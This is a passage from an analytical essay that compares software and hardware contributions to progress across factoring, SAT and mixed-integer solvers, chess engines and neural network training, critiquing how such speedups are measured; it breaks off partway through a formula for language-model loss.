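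Part of the reason is that nobody used much more compute. Factoring RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years, less than twice as many as RSA-768, though on faster cores. The ten-digit increase from RSA-240 to RSA-250 came almost entirely from more compute.

By the same formula, RSA-260 should take about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250, or about 7,000 core-years with the same program and processors. Scientific American has since reported that someone named Lu found a prime factor of RSA-260, but he gave almost no details beyond a remark, perhaps a joke, about using paper and pencil. The magazine supposes that he tried primes at random until one worked, which is almost impossible because there are more than 10^127 primes with 130 digits, the likely length of the factors. Anyone can check his answer with a single division, but nobody can tell whether it came from a better algorithm or more hardware until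 he explains his method and how much compute it used.

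## What happens when old and new software and hardware are swapped on other problems?

The discrete-logarithm records cover only three of the four combinations of old and new software and hardware. Fichte and colleagues covered all four for *Boolean satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. A formula might require "A or B", "C if A" and "not both B and C". Setting A and C to true and B to false meets all three conditions, so this formula is satisfiable. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 possible settings, far too many to try one by one. Engineers can write many scheduling and circuit-checking problems in this form.

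### Six solvers on two machines

A satisfiability solver guesses the value of one variable, works out which other values follow, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Since the late 1990s, the leading solvers have also used *clause learning*. After each contradiction, they add a condition to the formula that rules out the combination of guesses that caused it, so they don't try that combination again elsewhere in the search.

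Fichte and colleagues ran three older solvers and three newer ones on both a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems each one solved.

| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine | Added by the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | 23 |
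| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 | 118 |

Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve three more problems and MapleSat 118 more. MapleSat, which is 23 years newer than Grasp, solves only four more problems than Grasp on the old machine but 119 more on the new one. Software and hardware complement each other here, as in factoring, where a faster machine adds more digits with the better sieve.

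Fichte and colleagues found that MapleSat, which won an international solver competition in 2019, did worse on the old machine than MiniSat, a solver from 2008. MapleSat solved 77 problems there and MiniSat 84. On the new machine, MapleSat solved 195 and MiniSat 178. The researchers had no good explanation for MapleSat's poor result on the old machine, but they suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

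If tuning is the reason, this is adaptation to hardware. But MapleSat may also use methods that help only in a long search, just as the number field sieve is worth using only for long numbers. Running the solvers on the new machine with a much shorter time limit could separate the two explanations. If MapleSat still fell behind MiniSat, tuning for modern processors could not be the cause. The amount of memory can't explain the result, because the limit was the same on both machines, but the new one has much larger caches (small, fast memories on the processor), which usually help these solvers.

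Some other results suggest that software and hardware can complement each other without any tuning. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a series of solvers that represent different periods, all in a uniform style and without special hardware tricks. When a program simplified each formula first, his solver without clause learning solved 4 problems on the old machine and 45 on the new one. His solver with clause learning solved 31 on the old machine and 104 on the new one. Clause learning added 27 problems on the old machine and 59 on the new one.

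Fichte and colleagues did not plan to repeat the challenge soon. They thought an open call would lead developers to optimise modern solvers for old hardware, which would be unfair to the old solvers. But testing modern solvers optimised in this way would be more useful for answering Christiano's question about chess. If rewriting MapleSat for a Pentium III improved it greatly, much of its weakness on that machine must have come from tuning for newer ones.

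### How much of the credit belongs to software?

Fichte and colleagues compared new solvers on the old machine with old solvers on the new one. The new solvers won narrowly, solving an average of 94 problems against 80. They also won eight of the nine pairings between a new solver and an old one, though the paper counts seven. If a problem counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers solves it, the teams tie at 124. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* concludes that algorithms matter at least as much as hardware, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites this result when describing the two as equally important.

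The contest leaves out what happens when both improve. The next table shows the best result in each cell.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 (Grasp) | 93 (siege) |
| Best new solver | 106 (Glucose) | 195 (MapleSat) |

Together, new software and new hardware added 122 problems. If we upgrade the software first, it accounts for 33 of them, or 27 percent, and the new machine adds the other 89. If we upgrade the hardware first, it accounts for 20, and the new software adds the other 102, or 84 percent. Software's average across the two orders is 67.5 problems, or about 55 percent.

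On 1999 machines, better software alone would have solved 33 of the 122 extra problems, or 27 percent. Faster hardware alone would have solved 20, so if software had stopped improving in 2003, the other 102, or 84 percent, would have gone unsolved. The 55 percent average falls between these two figures because 69 of the 122 problems are solved only when both improve, and the averaging method credits half of those to software and half to hardware. This is a reasonable convention for anyone who needs shares that add up to 100 percent, but no measurement supports an equal split.

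The same calculation with other solvers shows how much the average can hide:

| Solvers compared | Software alone | Hardware alone | Only with both | Software's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in each cell | 33 | 20 | 69 | 55% |
| Each team's three solvers combined | 37 | 37 | 37 | 50% |
| Grasp and MapleSat | 4 | 3 | 115 | 50% |

Software gets half the credit in each of the last two rows, but the share of progress that needed both better software and better hardware was a third in one row and nearly all in the other. Forecasters need the separate figures to predict what happens when hardware stalls.

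All of these figures count problems from one list, and the choice of problems can favour one side. MapleSat's 195 is also close to the maximum of 200, so the test could not have shown a much larger joint gain.

### A speedup of 43 million

The most widely quoted claims about algorithms and hardware come from another kind of solver, used for linear and mixed-integer programming. *Linear programming* finds the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when the cost and every limit are weighted sums of the quantities involved. In *mixed-integer programming*, some of those quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to build.

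A mixed-integer solver first ignores the requirement that some quantities be whole numbers. If the answer is 2.5 factories, it splits the problem into two branches, one with at most two factories and one with at least three, and solves each the same way. It drops a branch when even the best fractional plan in that branch is worse than a whole-number plan it has already found. As in chess, better pruning saves more work when the tree of branches is large.

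The online discussion *does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* quotes an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel that appeared in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and linear-programming methods of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Grötschel credited faster processors with a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms with a factor of 43,000, for a combined speedup of 43 million.

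Nobody can have timed an 82-year calculation, but on a computer from 2003, which was 1,000 times faster, the old algorithm would take 30 days, so someone could have run it. The more serious limitation is that the example covers only one model. *big problems with big iron* (2011), a computer science blog post, uses it to illustrate the idea that every speedup is the product of a hardware factor and an algorithm factor. One can always write the total that way, but the satisfiability results show that the size of each factor may depend on which upgrade comes first.

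Robert Bixby, who worked on the commercial solver CPLEX and later at its competitor Gurobi, compared the speed of linear programming in 1988 and 2004 across many models. He found that better algorithms had made it 3,300 times faster on average, and better machines 1,600 times faster (Bixby 2012, *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*). For each model he used the fastest of three algorithms. In the mid-1980s, many people had thought that the main method was too mature to improve much further.

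For mixed-integer programming, Bixby ran 12 versions of CPLEX on 1,892 models, using identical computers. He measured each version's speedup over the one before and multiplied these together, which gave a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold for the versions from 1991 to 2007. But when Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of those versions directly, the average speedup was 68-fold.

Much of this gap can come from the way Bixby multiplied the gains. In each comparison he left out models that neither version could solve in 30,000 seconds. Suppose there are two models and a limit of 1,000 seconds, which also serves as the time for an unsolved model:

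| | Easy model | Hard model |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 100 seconds | unsolved |
| Version 2 | 10 seconds | unsolved |
| Version 3 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

Bixby's total combines gains on different sets of models, which can overstate the improvement. Suppose there are two models, one easy and one hard. From version 1 to version 2, only the easy model counts, and its gain is 10. From version 2 to version 3, the gains are 1 on the easy model and 100 on the hard one, with a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two steps gives 100, but comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives gains of 10 and 100, with a geometric mean of about 32. Lodi's 68, by contrast, understates the improvement. The 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the models in the time allowed, against 67 percent for the 2007 version, so the time limit hid much of the gain.

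Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Hernandez and Brown point out that the chief executive of Gurobi, who designed and analysed a benchmark covering 21 years of CPLEX and Gurobi releases, had an incentive to show a lot of progress. They also note that the benchmark's time limit causes it to understate progress, because the limit makes the weak early solvers look better than they were.

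Part of the improvement needed no new hardware or new ideas. The largest single gain in Bixby's series, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers of CPLEX added many techniques from the previous thirty years of research. In the 1980s, researchers had used modified commercial solvers to show that some of these techniques worked on real problems, but the solver companies had not adopted them.

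In other cases, hardware held the methods back. A mixed-integer program from the 1960s ran on an IBM computer that had only tape for storage, so the programmers had to make it follow each branch to the bottom before backing up, which Bixby calls very inefficient. Later machines let them search the branches in a better order.

### Nine-fold, fifty-fold and unsolved

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran several commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer, and compared the fastest from each period on each problem. The new solvers were about nine times faster at linear programming and 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming.

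They estimated the gain from hardware separately, partly with the section of CPLEX that solves network-flow problems. The old and new versions took exactly the same number of steps, so this code had apparently not changed in two decades. In slides by Koch and colleagues, the average time fell from 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III to 56 seconds on a modern desktop processor, a factor of about 20. The speedup was only half as large when other work kept the rest of the new processor busy.

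Multiplying the hardware and software factors gives total speedups of about 180 for linear programming and 1,000 for mixed-integer programming. The software factors were measured on new hardware, where the satisfiability solvers also gained most. Koch and colleagues could not run the full swap because modern solvers that depend on recent processor instructions don't work on the old machine. Some of the software gain also comes from adapting to new hardware. The new solvers could use eight processor cores, which doesn't help on a single-core computer, while the old mixed-integer solvers could use only one.

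The hardware measurement also allows a rough estimate of software progress in satisfiability solving. If processors improved by the same amount per clock cycle in both studies, Fichte and colleagues' 2019 machine was about 24 times as fast as their 1999 machine. The two combined teams tied at 124 problems, so better software helped about as much as 24 times the compute at that level. This is only a guess, because different programs gain different amounts from a new processor.

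The next table compares the rates of software progress for linear and mixed-integer programming.

| Problems and period | Gain from software | Years to halve the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1988 to 2004 (Bixby) | 3,300 | 1.4 |
| Linear, 2001 to 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 9 | 6.3 |
| Mixed-integer, 1991 to 2007, multiplied by version (Bixby) | 29,000 | 1.1 |
| Mixed-integer, 1991 to 2007, direct comparison (Lodi) | 68 | 2.6 |
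| Mixed-integer, 2001 to 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 50 | 3.5 |

Progress in linear programming algorithms seems to have slowed. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had barely improved since 2004. The comparison is much less clear for mixed-integer programming, because the factor of 50 leaves out the problems on which software made the most difference.

That factor covers only 105 of the 339 mixed-integer problems in the test, the ones that both generations of solvers finished within a day. In the newest collection, 149 of the 240 problems were too hard for any old solver to finish in 24 hours, even on the modern computer. (One passage of the paper gives 156, but its figure of 62 percent fits 149.) The new solvers finished these 149 problems in 104 seconds on average. The comparison somewhat favors the new solvers, because Koch and colleagues left out problems that the new solvers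 couldn't finish in six hours. They also warn that developers tune new solvers on these same collections.

Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed, so there is no correct speedup for these problems. Koch and colleagues show what happens if one invents a time for every unsolved problem:

| Time limit | Unsolved problems count as the limit | Unsolved problems count as ten times the limit |
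|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 |

The speedup for the same solvers and problems is 37 or 1,647, depending on the rule. Koch and colleagues therefore prefer to report the factor of 50 and the number of newly solvable problems separately.

More hardware probably wouldn't have helped the old solvers much. Across the whole test, only 14 of the problems they solved took them between two and 24 hours, so twelve times as much computing time added few solutions. This is like an old chess engine that can't catch up with a new one with any practical amount of compute. Grasp shows the same pattern, since it solved just three more problems on a machine twenty years newer. According to Koch and colleagues, a problem that nobody could solve almost always becomes solvable through a better algorithm. Better hardware and software then both reduce the solving time, and once the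 problem is easy, nearly all further gains come from hardware.

The speedup varied widely between problems. One problem took the old solvers 32 hours on the Pentium III and takes the new ones less than three seconds on the modern computer, a speedup of about 44,000. The old search visited 28,354 nodes, while the new one visited only one. The speedup was only 57 on another problem, where the new solver still visited about 193,000 nodes.

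These improvements also change how much new hardware helps. New processors gain power mainly by adding cores, which let a solver examine many branches at once, but a problem solved at the first node has no branches to divide among them. The number of such problems rose from 2 to 25 among the 339 in the test. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithms now work together less well than they used to. So even within a single field, how well software and hardware complement each other depends on whether the new machine is faster at the work the new algorithm still has to do.

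### Are solvers typical?

Sherry and Thompson object to drawing general conclusions from examples like Grötschel's. The president's advisers had written that gains from algorithms had far exceeded gains from processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson traced the evidence for this claim to linear solvers, which may not represent algorithms in general. They therefore searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms that textbook authors considered important.

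Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, mostly because a method whose work grew exponentially with problem size gave way to one whose work grew far more slowly. The median family improved by 6 percent a year for problems of size 1,000, 15 percent for size 1 million and 28 percent for size 1 billion. Its rate of improvement overtakes that of hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion.

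Algorithms also improve unevenly, which averages over many years don't show. For example, one family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first published method, in 1977, needed about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 a method needed only about n steps, a trillion-fold improvement for a list of a million numbers. No comparable improvement has been possible since, because any method has to read the whole list. Hardware improved much more steadily over the same decades.

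The survey measures a different kind of progress, so it does not show how typical the solvers are. Sherry and Thompson count the steps an algorithm needs in the worst case, and they treat a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement, since large problems remain infeasible either way. All known methods for satisfiability take exponential time in the worst case, so the progress from Grasp to MapleSat would count as zero, even though MapleSat solves 119 more problems on the new machine.

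Linear programming shows the opposite mismatch. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found the first method whose running time doesn't grow exponentially in the worst case, a major advance by the survey's standard. According to Bixby, people soon stopped using it for practical calculations, and the simplex method from the 1940s remained one of the main tools. The 3,300-fold gain that Bixby measured came later, partly from faster versions of the simplex method.

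## How far can equal-performance comparisons be trusted?

An equal-performance comparison works only if the old program can reach the new one's level. Koch and colleagues could calculate a speedup of either 37 or 1,647 for the same solvers, because the old ones never finished many of the problems. The same difficulty arises in chess when the old engine loses every game.

### An engine that never scores

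In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tried to measure how much compute Rebel 6 needs to match a modern engine. Rebel was among the strongest engines from 1980 to 2005. He gave it the same time as Stockfish 14, about a minute per game, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Any large enough gap in strength could produce that score, so he could not report a compute ratio.

Hippke had expected one draw in 2,199 games, based on ratings of 2,415 for Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium and 3,544 for Stockfish 13. But for that gap of 1,129 points, the Elo formula gives Rebel an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(1129/400)), or 0.0015 points per game. A draw counts as half a point, so that is one draw in about 333 games. Rebel should have drawn about three of the 1,000 games, and more on a modern computer.

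If three draws are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5 percent. So the true gap was probably at least 1,129 points, even though Rebel ran on much faster hardware than a Pentium. Stockfish 14 is stronger than version 13, and Rebel lost time communicating through an adaptor. The formula may also be unreliable for gaps this large.

Leaving out pairs like this makes software progress look too slow, because only the pairs with smaller gaps remain. Slowing Stockfish down until Rebel can compete gives a usable ratio, but only at Rebel's level of play. To get a ratio at Stockfish's level, an experimenter could take a series of increasingly strong engines, give each one more time until it matches the next, and multiply the ratios. The product would probably be too low, because each ratio comes from a lower level of play than Stockfish's and the ratios tend to grow with the level of play.

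At the other extreme, nearly every game is a draw. Two engines can then finish level even though one is still weaker, so the comparison underestimates how much compute the old engine needs. John Kominek, a participant in the forum discussion by mclane and colleagues, estimates that this happens at about one mistake per 1,000 moves. He expects ratings to level off near 4,000 with the varied starting positions he used, and thinks 4,500 is reasonable with lopsided openings. Whether an old engine can ever catch up may therefore depend partly on the openings.

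### Ratings from different pools

A rating measures a player's results against a particular set of opponents, so Stockfish 13's lead over Stockfish 3 can be either 631 or 379 points. The larger figure comes from games between Stockfish versions, which share most of their knowledge, and this may let a small improvement decide more games.

The two figures imply very different amounts of compute. Stockfish 3 gained an average of 63 points per doubling of compute in Hippke's test. At that rate, it would need about 65 times the compute to make up 379 points and about 1,000 times to make up 631. Matching the two engines directly gave a factor of 32.

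No conversion rate works for every engine. Kominek measured how much five versions of Stockfish gained from each doubling of the positions they searched. The largest gain was 100 points for version 1.31, 229 for version 11 and 319 for version 16, which gained that much only when searching very few positions.

Before running his tests, Hippke predicted in the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that software would account for about 70 percent of progress. He compared 700 rating points from eight years of Stockfish development with 375 from hardware. Another commenter objected that ratings from Stockfish playing itself overestimate the gain from software. The hardware figure was also too low by Hippke's own assumptions. With 400 times the compute and 70 points per doubling, hardware would add about 605 points, which reduces software's share to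 54 percent.

Engine ratings are also hard to compare with human ratings, because only games between people and engines can connect the two scales, and strong engines now play few serious games against people. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso, in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, subtract Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 from Stockfish's 3,547 and conclude that Stockfish is 665 points better. But the Elo formula uses only differences between ratings, so an engine list could add 100 points to every engine without changing its predictions for games between engines. Stockfish's lead over Carlsen would then be 765 points.

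The possible error in Hippke's estimate of when a PC could have beaten Kasparov is modest. Doubling the compute adds about 100 points to Stockfish 8's rating near Kasparov's level, so a 100-point mismatch between the rating scales would change the required compute by a factor of two, in either direction.

### The jump of 2008

In 2008, the Swedish list got faster computers at the same time as Rybka 3 arrived. To separate the two effects, Grace looked at lists that had kept the same hardware. The top ratings on those lists also jumped, so Rybka 3 really was much stronger. The jump on the Swedish list was about 120 points larger, and the average program on that list gained about the same amount.

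AI Impacts, a research project that looks for sudden jumps in technology, counts the change as about four years of progress at once and attributes it partly to the new computers. Progress on the Swedish list had been about 50 points a year until then, so four years would be around 200 points. The 120 points from hardware would be more than half of that, so treating the whole jump as software progress would overestimate the software gain by more than a factor of two.

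Ratings can also jump when neither hardware nor software has changed. At the start of 2012, the top engines on another list all fell by around 200 points, although the old versions were still available. Grace suspected a change in the rating method. The best protection is to keep some unchanged programs on the list and rate them before and after every change. Their average shift shows how much of a jump did not come from new software, though a new engine may gain more or less than they do from the same computer.

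### What counts as the same amount of compute?

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke put the error in his compute estimates at perhaps 20 percent, and certainly less than 50. But when he later counted positions instead of instructions, his estimate of when a PC could play at Kasparov's level moved by three years. If PCs doubled in speed every two years, that is a difference of nearly a factor of three in compute. Even if part of that shift was a misreading, the choice of unit can matter more than measurement error, which is all his margin covered.

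Instructions are a poor unit of computation because some do more than others. Many chess programs store the board as a set of 64-bit numbers, with one bit per square. A 64-bit processor can combine two of these numbers in one instruction, while an 8-bit processor needs at least eight. Modern vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, widen the difference.

The number of positions searched is also an imperfect measure of compute. Kominek warns that the work Stockfish does per position has changed by a factor of about two over its history. If a new version searches 100 times fewer positions but spends twice as long on each, it reduces compute only 50-fold. Counting positions would then overstate the software gain, and it would understate the gain if the new version spent less time on each position.

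A badly chosen unit can even reverse the result. One participant in the discussion by mclane and colleagues cited a measure that divides an engine's Elo rating by the processor's transistor count times its clock speed. By this measure, early programmers seem to have got more out of their machines, but it favours slow computers whatever software they run. If an engine rated 2,000 moves to a processor twice as fast and gains 80 points, its score falls by almost half, though nobody has changed the program.

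Measuring hardware by its cost avoids having to define an operation, but hardware prices have not fallen at the same rate for every program. Thompson, Ge and Manso found that none of the published price indexes came close to fitting the chess and Go systems whose costs they knew. They estimated that the price of computing fell more than twice as fast for Go programs as for chess programs, perhaps because Go programs had moved to graphics processors.

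In factoring, comparing core-years from different processors credits software with some of the gains from better chips. Boudot and colleagues avoided this in their discrete-logarithm test by using identical processors. Running both programs on a second machine would show how much the ratio of their computing times depends on the processor.

### Code on the wrong machine

Even on identical hardware, one program may be at a disadvantage. According to Hippke, almost all chess engines before about 1996 either couldn't use several processor cores or used them badly. On a 16-core PC, such an engine may leave 15 cores idle, and counting all 16 would then overestimate the compute it needs by a factor of 16.

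Some of these handicaps are unrelated to chess. Hippke wanted to test the 1997 version of Fritz, but versions before 2001 could not connect to the program that runs automated matches. He used Rebel instead, with an adaptor so slow that he had to let Rebel exceed its time limit by up to a second. Delays like this could weaken Rebel considerably in such a short game. Christiano wanted experimenters to subtract such overheads and estimate what the old program would need if someone had adapted it properly.

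New programs have the opposite problem on old machines, because almost nobody writes for those machines. One exception is Phoenix Chess, an amateur engine for the TI-99/4A, an early home computer with very little memory. According to mclane and colleagues, it consistently beats Video Chess, the machine's only commercial chess program, released in 1979. But it is so slow that it is practically unplayable except on an emulator running much faster than the real computer. The programmer wrote it in a version of Pascal that runs more slowly than machine code, so the result shows little about how well a modern engine could play on that machine.

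A more demanding test would be to write a new engine for the Mephisto Nigel Short, a dedicated chess computer with a 5 MHz processor and 8 kilobytes of working memory. mclane and colleagues suggest trying to beat the program that Ed Schröder, the creator of Rebel, wrote for it. That program is rated 1,950 on the Swedish list, and mclane doubts that younger programmers could beat it with similar resources. If he is right, decades of new ideas have added almost no playing strength at that level on that machine.

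These handicaps distort Christiano's two matches in opposite directions, which widens the gap between them. Poorly adapted new code makes the software gain on old hardware look too small, and poorly adapted old code makes the gain on new hardware look too large. Some of the gap reflects the adaptation he wanted to measure, but any part caused by a slow adaptor or an unsuitable programming language does not.

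### Compute spent before the game

Engines can also use results computed in advance. An *endgame table* lists the outcome of every position with only a few pieces left, so the engine can look up the answer instead of searching. The tables for up to seven pieces take up 140 terabytes, and Hippke estimates that they add about 50 Elo. If doubling the compute adds 63 points, as it did for Stockfish 3, the tables have the same effect as about 1.7 times as much compute during a game. That is small compared with a ratio of 32, and Hippke left the tables out of his tests anyway.

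Automated testing is much harder to exclude, because its results are in the code itself. Kominek describes the computers the Stockfish team uses for testing as effectively a supercomputer cluster, although most people run Stockfish on PCs and phones. He thinks the current engine would not exist if its developers had been limited to phones (mclane and colleagues). Using a version of Stockfish that predates its neural network, as Christiano had in mind, excludes the compute used to train networks but not the compute used for these tests.

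Whether development time matters depends on what the comparison is for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing a new engine takes 10 million hours of processor time and saves one hour every time someone analyses a game. After 10 million games, the engine has saved as much time as it took to develop. After a billion, the development time is only 1 percent of the time saved, so a user can ignore it. But it still matters to someone who wants to know what researchers could have achieved with the computers of 1995, because those researchers might never have had 10 million hours of processor time.

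An experimenter could avoid overestimating what human ideas alone can achieve by reporting development compute separately, or by using only methods that people could have developed on the older machines. Kominek doubts that anyone can divide the credit completely, because better computers help programmers write better engines. He calls this a causal loop.

### Problems with a good record

Grace warned that readers should treat many of her estimates "as being optimistic rather than representative", because fast progress attracts more reports. She trusted competitions more than historical surveys, because their organisers choose the problems before they know how much the programs will improve.

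Her data on satisfiability solvers show how large the difference can be. In competitions between 2007 and 2011, performance improved by 5 to 15 percent a year. She also reproduced a table by the computer scientist João Marques-Silva, who had chosen problems to illustrate how fast solvers were improving. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 180,000-fold speedup, or more than fivefold a year on average. Faster hardware may account for some of this, since it's unclear which computers he used. A second table, also based on his results, lists only 311 seconds for the same problem with a solver from 1994.

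Competition results can mislead too. Grace found that, among randomly generated problems, types that had taken more than 100 seconds took only 12 percent as long two years later, while types that had taken less than a second took 57 percent longer. Better methods may help most on hard problems, but a type that happened to go badly in one competition will also usually look better in the next, even if the solvers haven't changed. The pattern disappeared when Grace used slower runs to represent each type.

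Grace also expected easily measured qualities to improve faster than the ones people care about, partly because developers aim for what is easy to measure. Speech recognition, for example, is easier to test in a quiet room than in all the places where people might want to use it.

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that chess is biased in the other direction. Chess has a long, steady record because nobody found a breakthrough that solved it early, so a study of chess leaves out problems where one paper cut the compute needed by a factor of 10^20. The commenter thought the results were probably useless for predicting AI if Christiano had chosen chess only because it is easy to measure.

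Christiano replied that he knew of very few such breakthroughs on problems people already cared about. He would rather learn how several fields had developed than refuse to generalise from any of them. This is reasonable if researchers choose the fields before knowing their results, as Sherry and Thompson did by starting from textbooks. Chess and factoring became standard examples partly because their records are so good, so we can learn little about a typical problem from their average.

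### Two inputs that rise together

Thompson, Ge and Manso avoided several of these difficulties by not running old programs. They collected historical data on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power. They then fitted a straight line, which explained 88 percent of the variation in performance for chess, 49 percent for Go, and up to 94 percent for weather forecasting. MIT's *Neil Thompson on computing power and innovation* describes these percentages as the share of improvements that computing power explains.

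But a close fit does not show what caused the improvement. Suppose computing power doubles every year, each doubling adds 20 Elo, and better software adds another 30 a year. Ratings then rise by 50 points a year. A line fitted to computing power alone will fit perfectly and give 50 points per doubling, which attributes the entire gain to hardware even though hardware produced only 40 percent of it. A line fitted to the calendar year would fit just as well.

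Thompson, Ge and Manso argue that engineers already knew from experiments that more computing power improves results. Weather forecasters, for instance, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast gets better. Organisations also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers, which they would hardly have done if the machines didn't help. Both arguments are good evidence that computing power helps, but neither shows how much of the total improvement came from it. Thompson, Ge and Manso themselves say that their estimates implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

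As a check, they also compared changes in performance with changes in computing power, which removes the shared upward trend. The table gives the results for the two games, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Original data | Changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: Elo per tenfold increase in compute | 242 (16) | 93 (55) |
| Chess: variation explained | 88% | 3% |
| Go: Elo per tenfold increase in compute | 246 (24) | 209 (37) |
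| Go: variation explained | 49% | 24% |

The result for Go holds up fairly well, but the one for chess nearly disappears. If a tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, growth in computing power accounts for about 90 percent of the yearly gain in chess ratings. If it adds 93 points, that growth accounts for about a third, though the standard error is large enough that the true share could be anywhere from near zero to around three quarters.

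The lower figure may be too low. The check measures only immediate effects, but programmers may need years to make full use of a faster machine. Errors in the data for individual programs also weaken the measured relationship. The check uses 82 observations for chess where the original used 31, so the two results don't come from the same data. The Deep Blue team had planned on a gain of 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed, which would attribute about three quarters of the improvement to computing power.

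Programs that don't follow the trend could help separate the effects of better algorithms and faster hardware. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second in the 1990s, more than twice as many as Stockfish on a good PC in 2021, yet Stockfish is far stronger. A line fitted only to computing power leaves this difference unexplained. The rating data also switch in 2006 from human-computer games to games between computers, so part of the later rise may come from the change of scale.

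Adding the year to the calculation would not solve everything, because developers choose how much compute to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines this problem in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' work on language models. If developers with better methods also use more data, a regression attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. The regression overestimates progress if developers use less data because their methods are better.

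In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when better methods were correlated with more data and 93 percent when they were correlated with less, with a correlation of strength 0.5 in each case. These figures depend heavily on how much developers are assumed to differ. He proposes running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding cases where compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the algorithm. A swap experiment serves much the same purpose, since the experimenter decides which program runs on which machine.

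### What to settle before the first game

Christiano's plan for chess starts by choosing an old year for which a leading engine and the speed of typical computers are both known. Hippke suggested 1997, because engines had by then begun to use standard protocols that make automated matches possible, and modern engines could still fit into the memory of the time. Another commenter recommended Stockfish 11 as the modern engine, because later versions use neural networks and need more memory than a 1997 PC had.

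The experimenter would first measure how many positions per second each engine searches on each machine. They would then measure each engine's rating at many numbers of positions per move, once with the old machine's memory and once with the new machine's. The resulting four curves would show the hardware-equivalent gain at every level of play that both engines can reach, so the experimenter wouldn't have to choose a single reference level.

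Experimenters can also change the result if they make other decisions after seeing the games. Christiano wanted the old engine to run on one processor, with similar time limits for both periods and without opening books or endgame tables. He also wanted a third engine to check the ratings. He didn't think letting engines calculate during the opponent's turn was worthwhile, and expected it to change the answer by at most a factor of two. He hoped that uncertainty about what counts as an operation would also be only about a factor of two for home computers.

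The plan also needs a limit on how long the old engine may think. Christiano expected that giving it enough compute to win might be too expensive, and was willing to accept rough bounds from a few games. If the old engine still loses with 1,000 times the new engine's compute, the experimenter can report a gain of more than 1,000-fold, as with Zhukov's match between Fruit and Stockfish. To make the result easier to check, Christiano asked for the raw data and full instructions, and planned to invite criticism before he paid the rest of the prize.

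## Does training neural networks show the same tradeoff?

Making a neural network usually takes more computation than running it. Training starts from random values for the network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its answers, and adjusts them over many examples until the answers improve. Most comparisons of AI methods therefore measure development compute, which the chess and factoring comparisons mostly left out. Researchers fix a result, such as labeling a certain share of photographs correctly, and compare how much training compute each year's methods need to reach it. They count this compute in arithmetic operations, so faster chips don't affect the figure.

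Language models, which predict the next word or word fragment in a text, are scored on a finer scale, called *loss*. A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word or fragment that came next. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200, and a loss of 4.4 to about 1 in 80. No model can reach a loss of zero, because people's next words are never fully predictable.

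### Estimates from 2020 to 2024

Hernandez and Brown trained image classifiers newer than AlexNet until each matched its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, reaching that accuracy took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a halving roughly every 15 or 16 months. Like the first of Christiano's two chess matches, this test measures new methods at an old, modest level of performance.

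Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used a similar approach on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still builds on both figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, puts the efficiency gain at 2 to 6 times a year.

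Nobody trained a network with the methods of 2012 and the compute of 2023, so the language-model estimate relies on a formula. In simplified form it is:

loss = E + A / (gᵗ × C)^α

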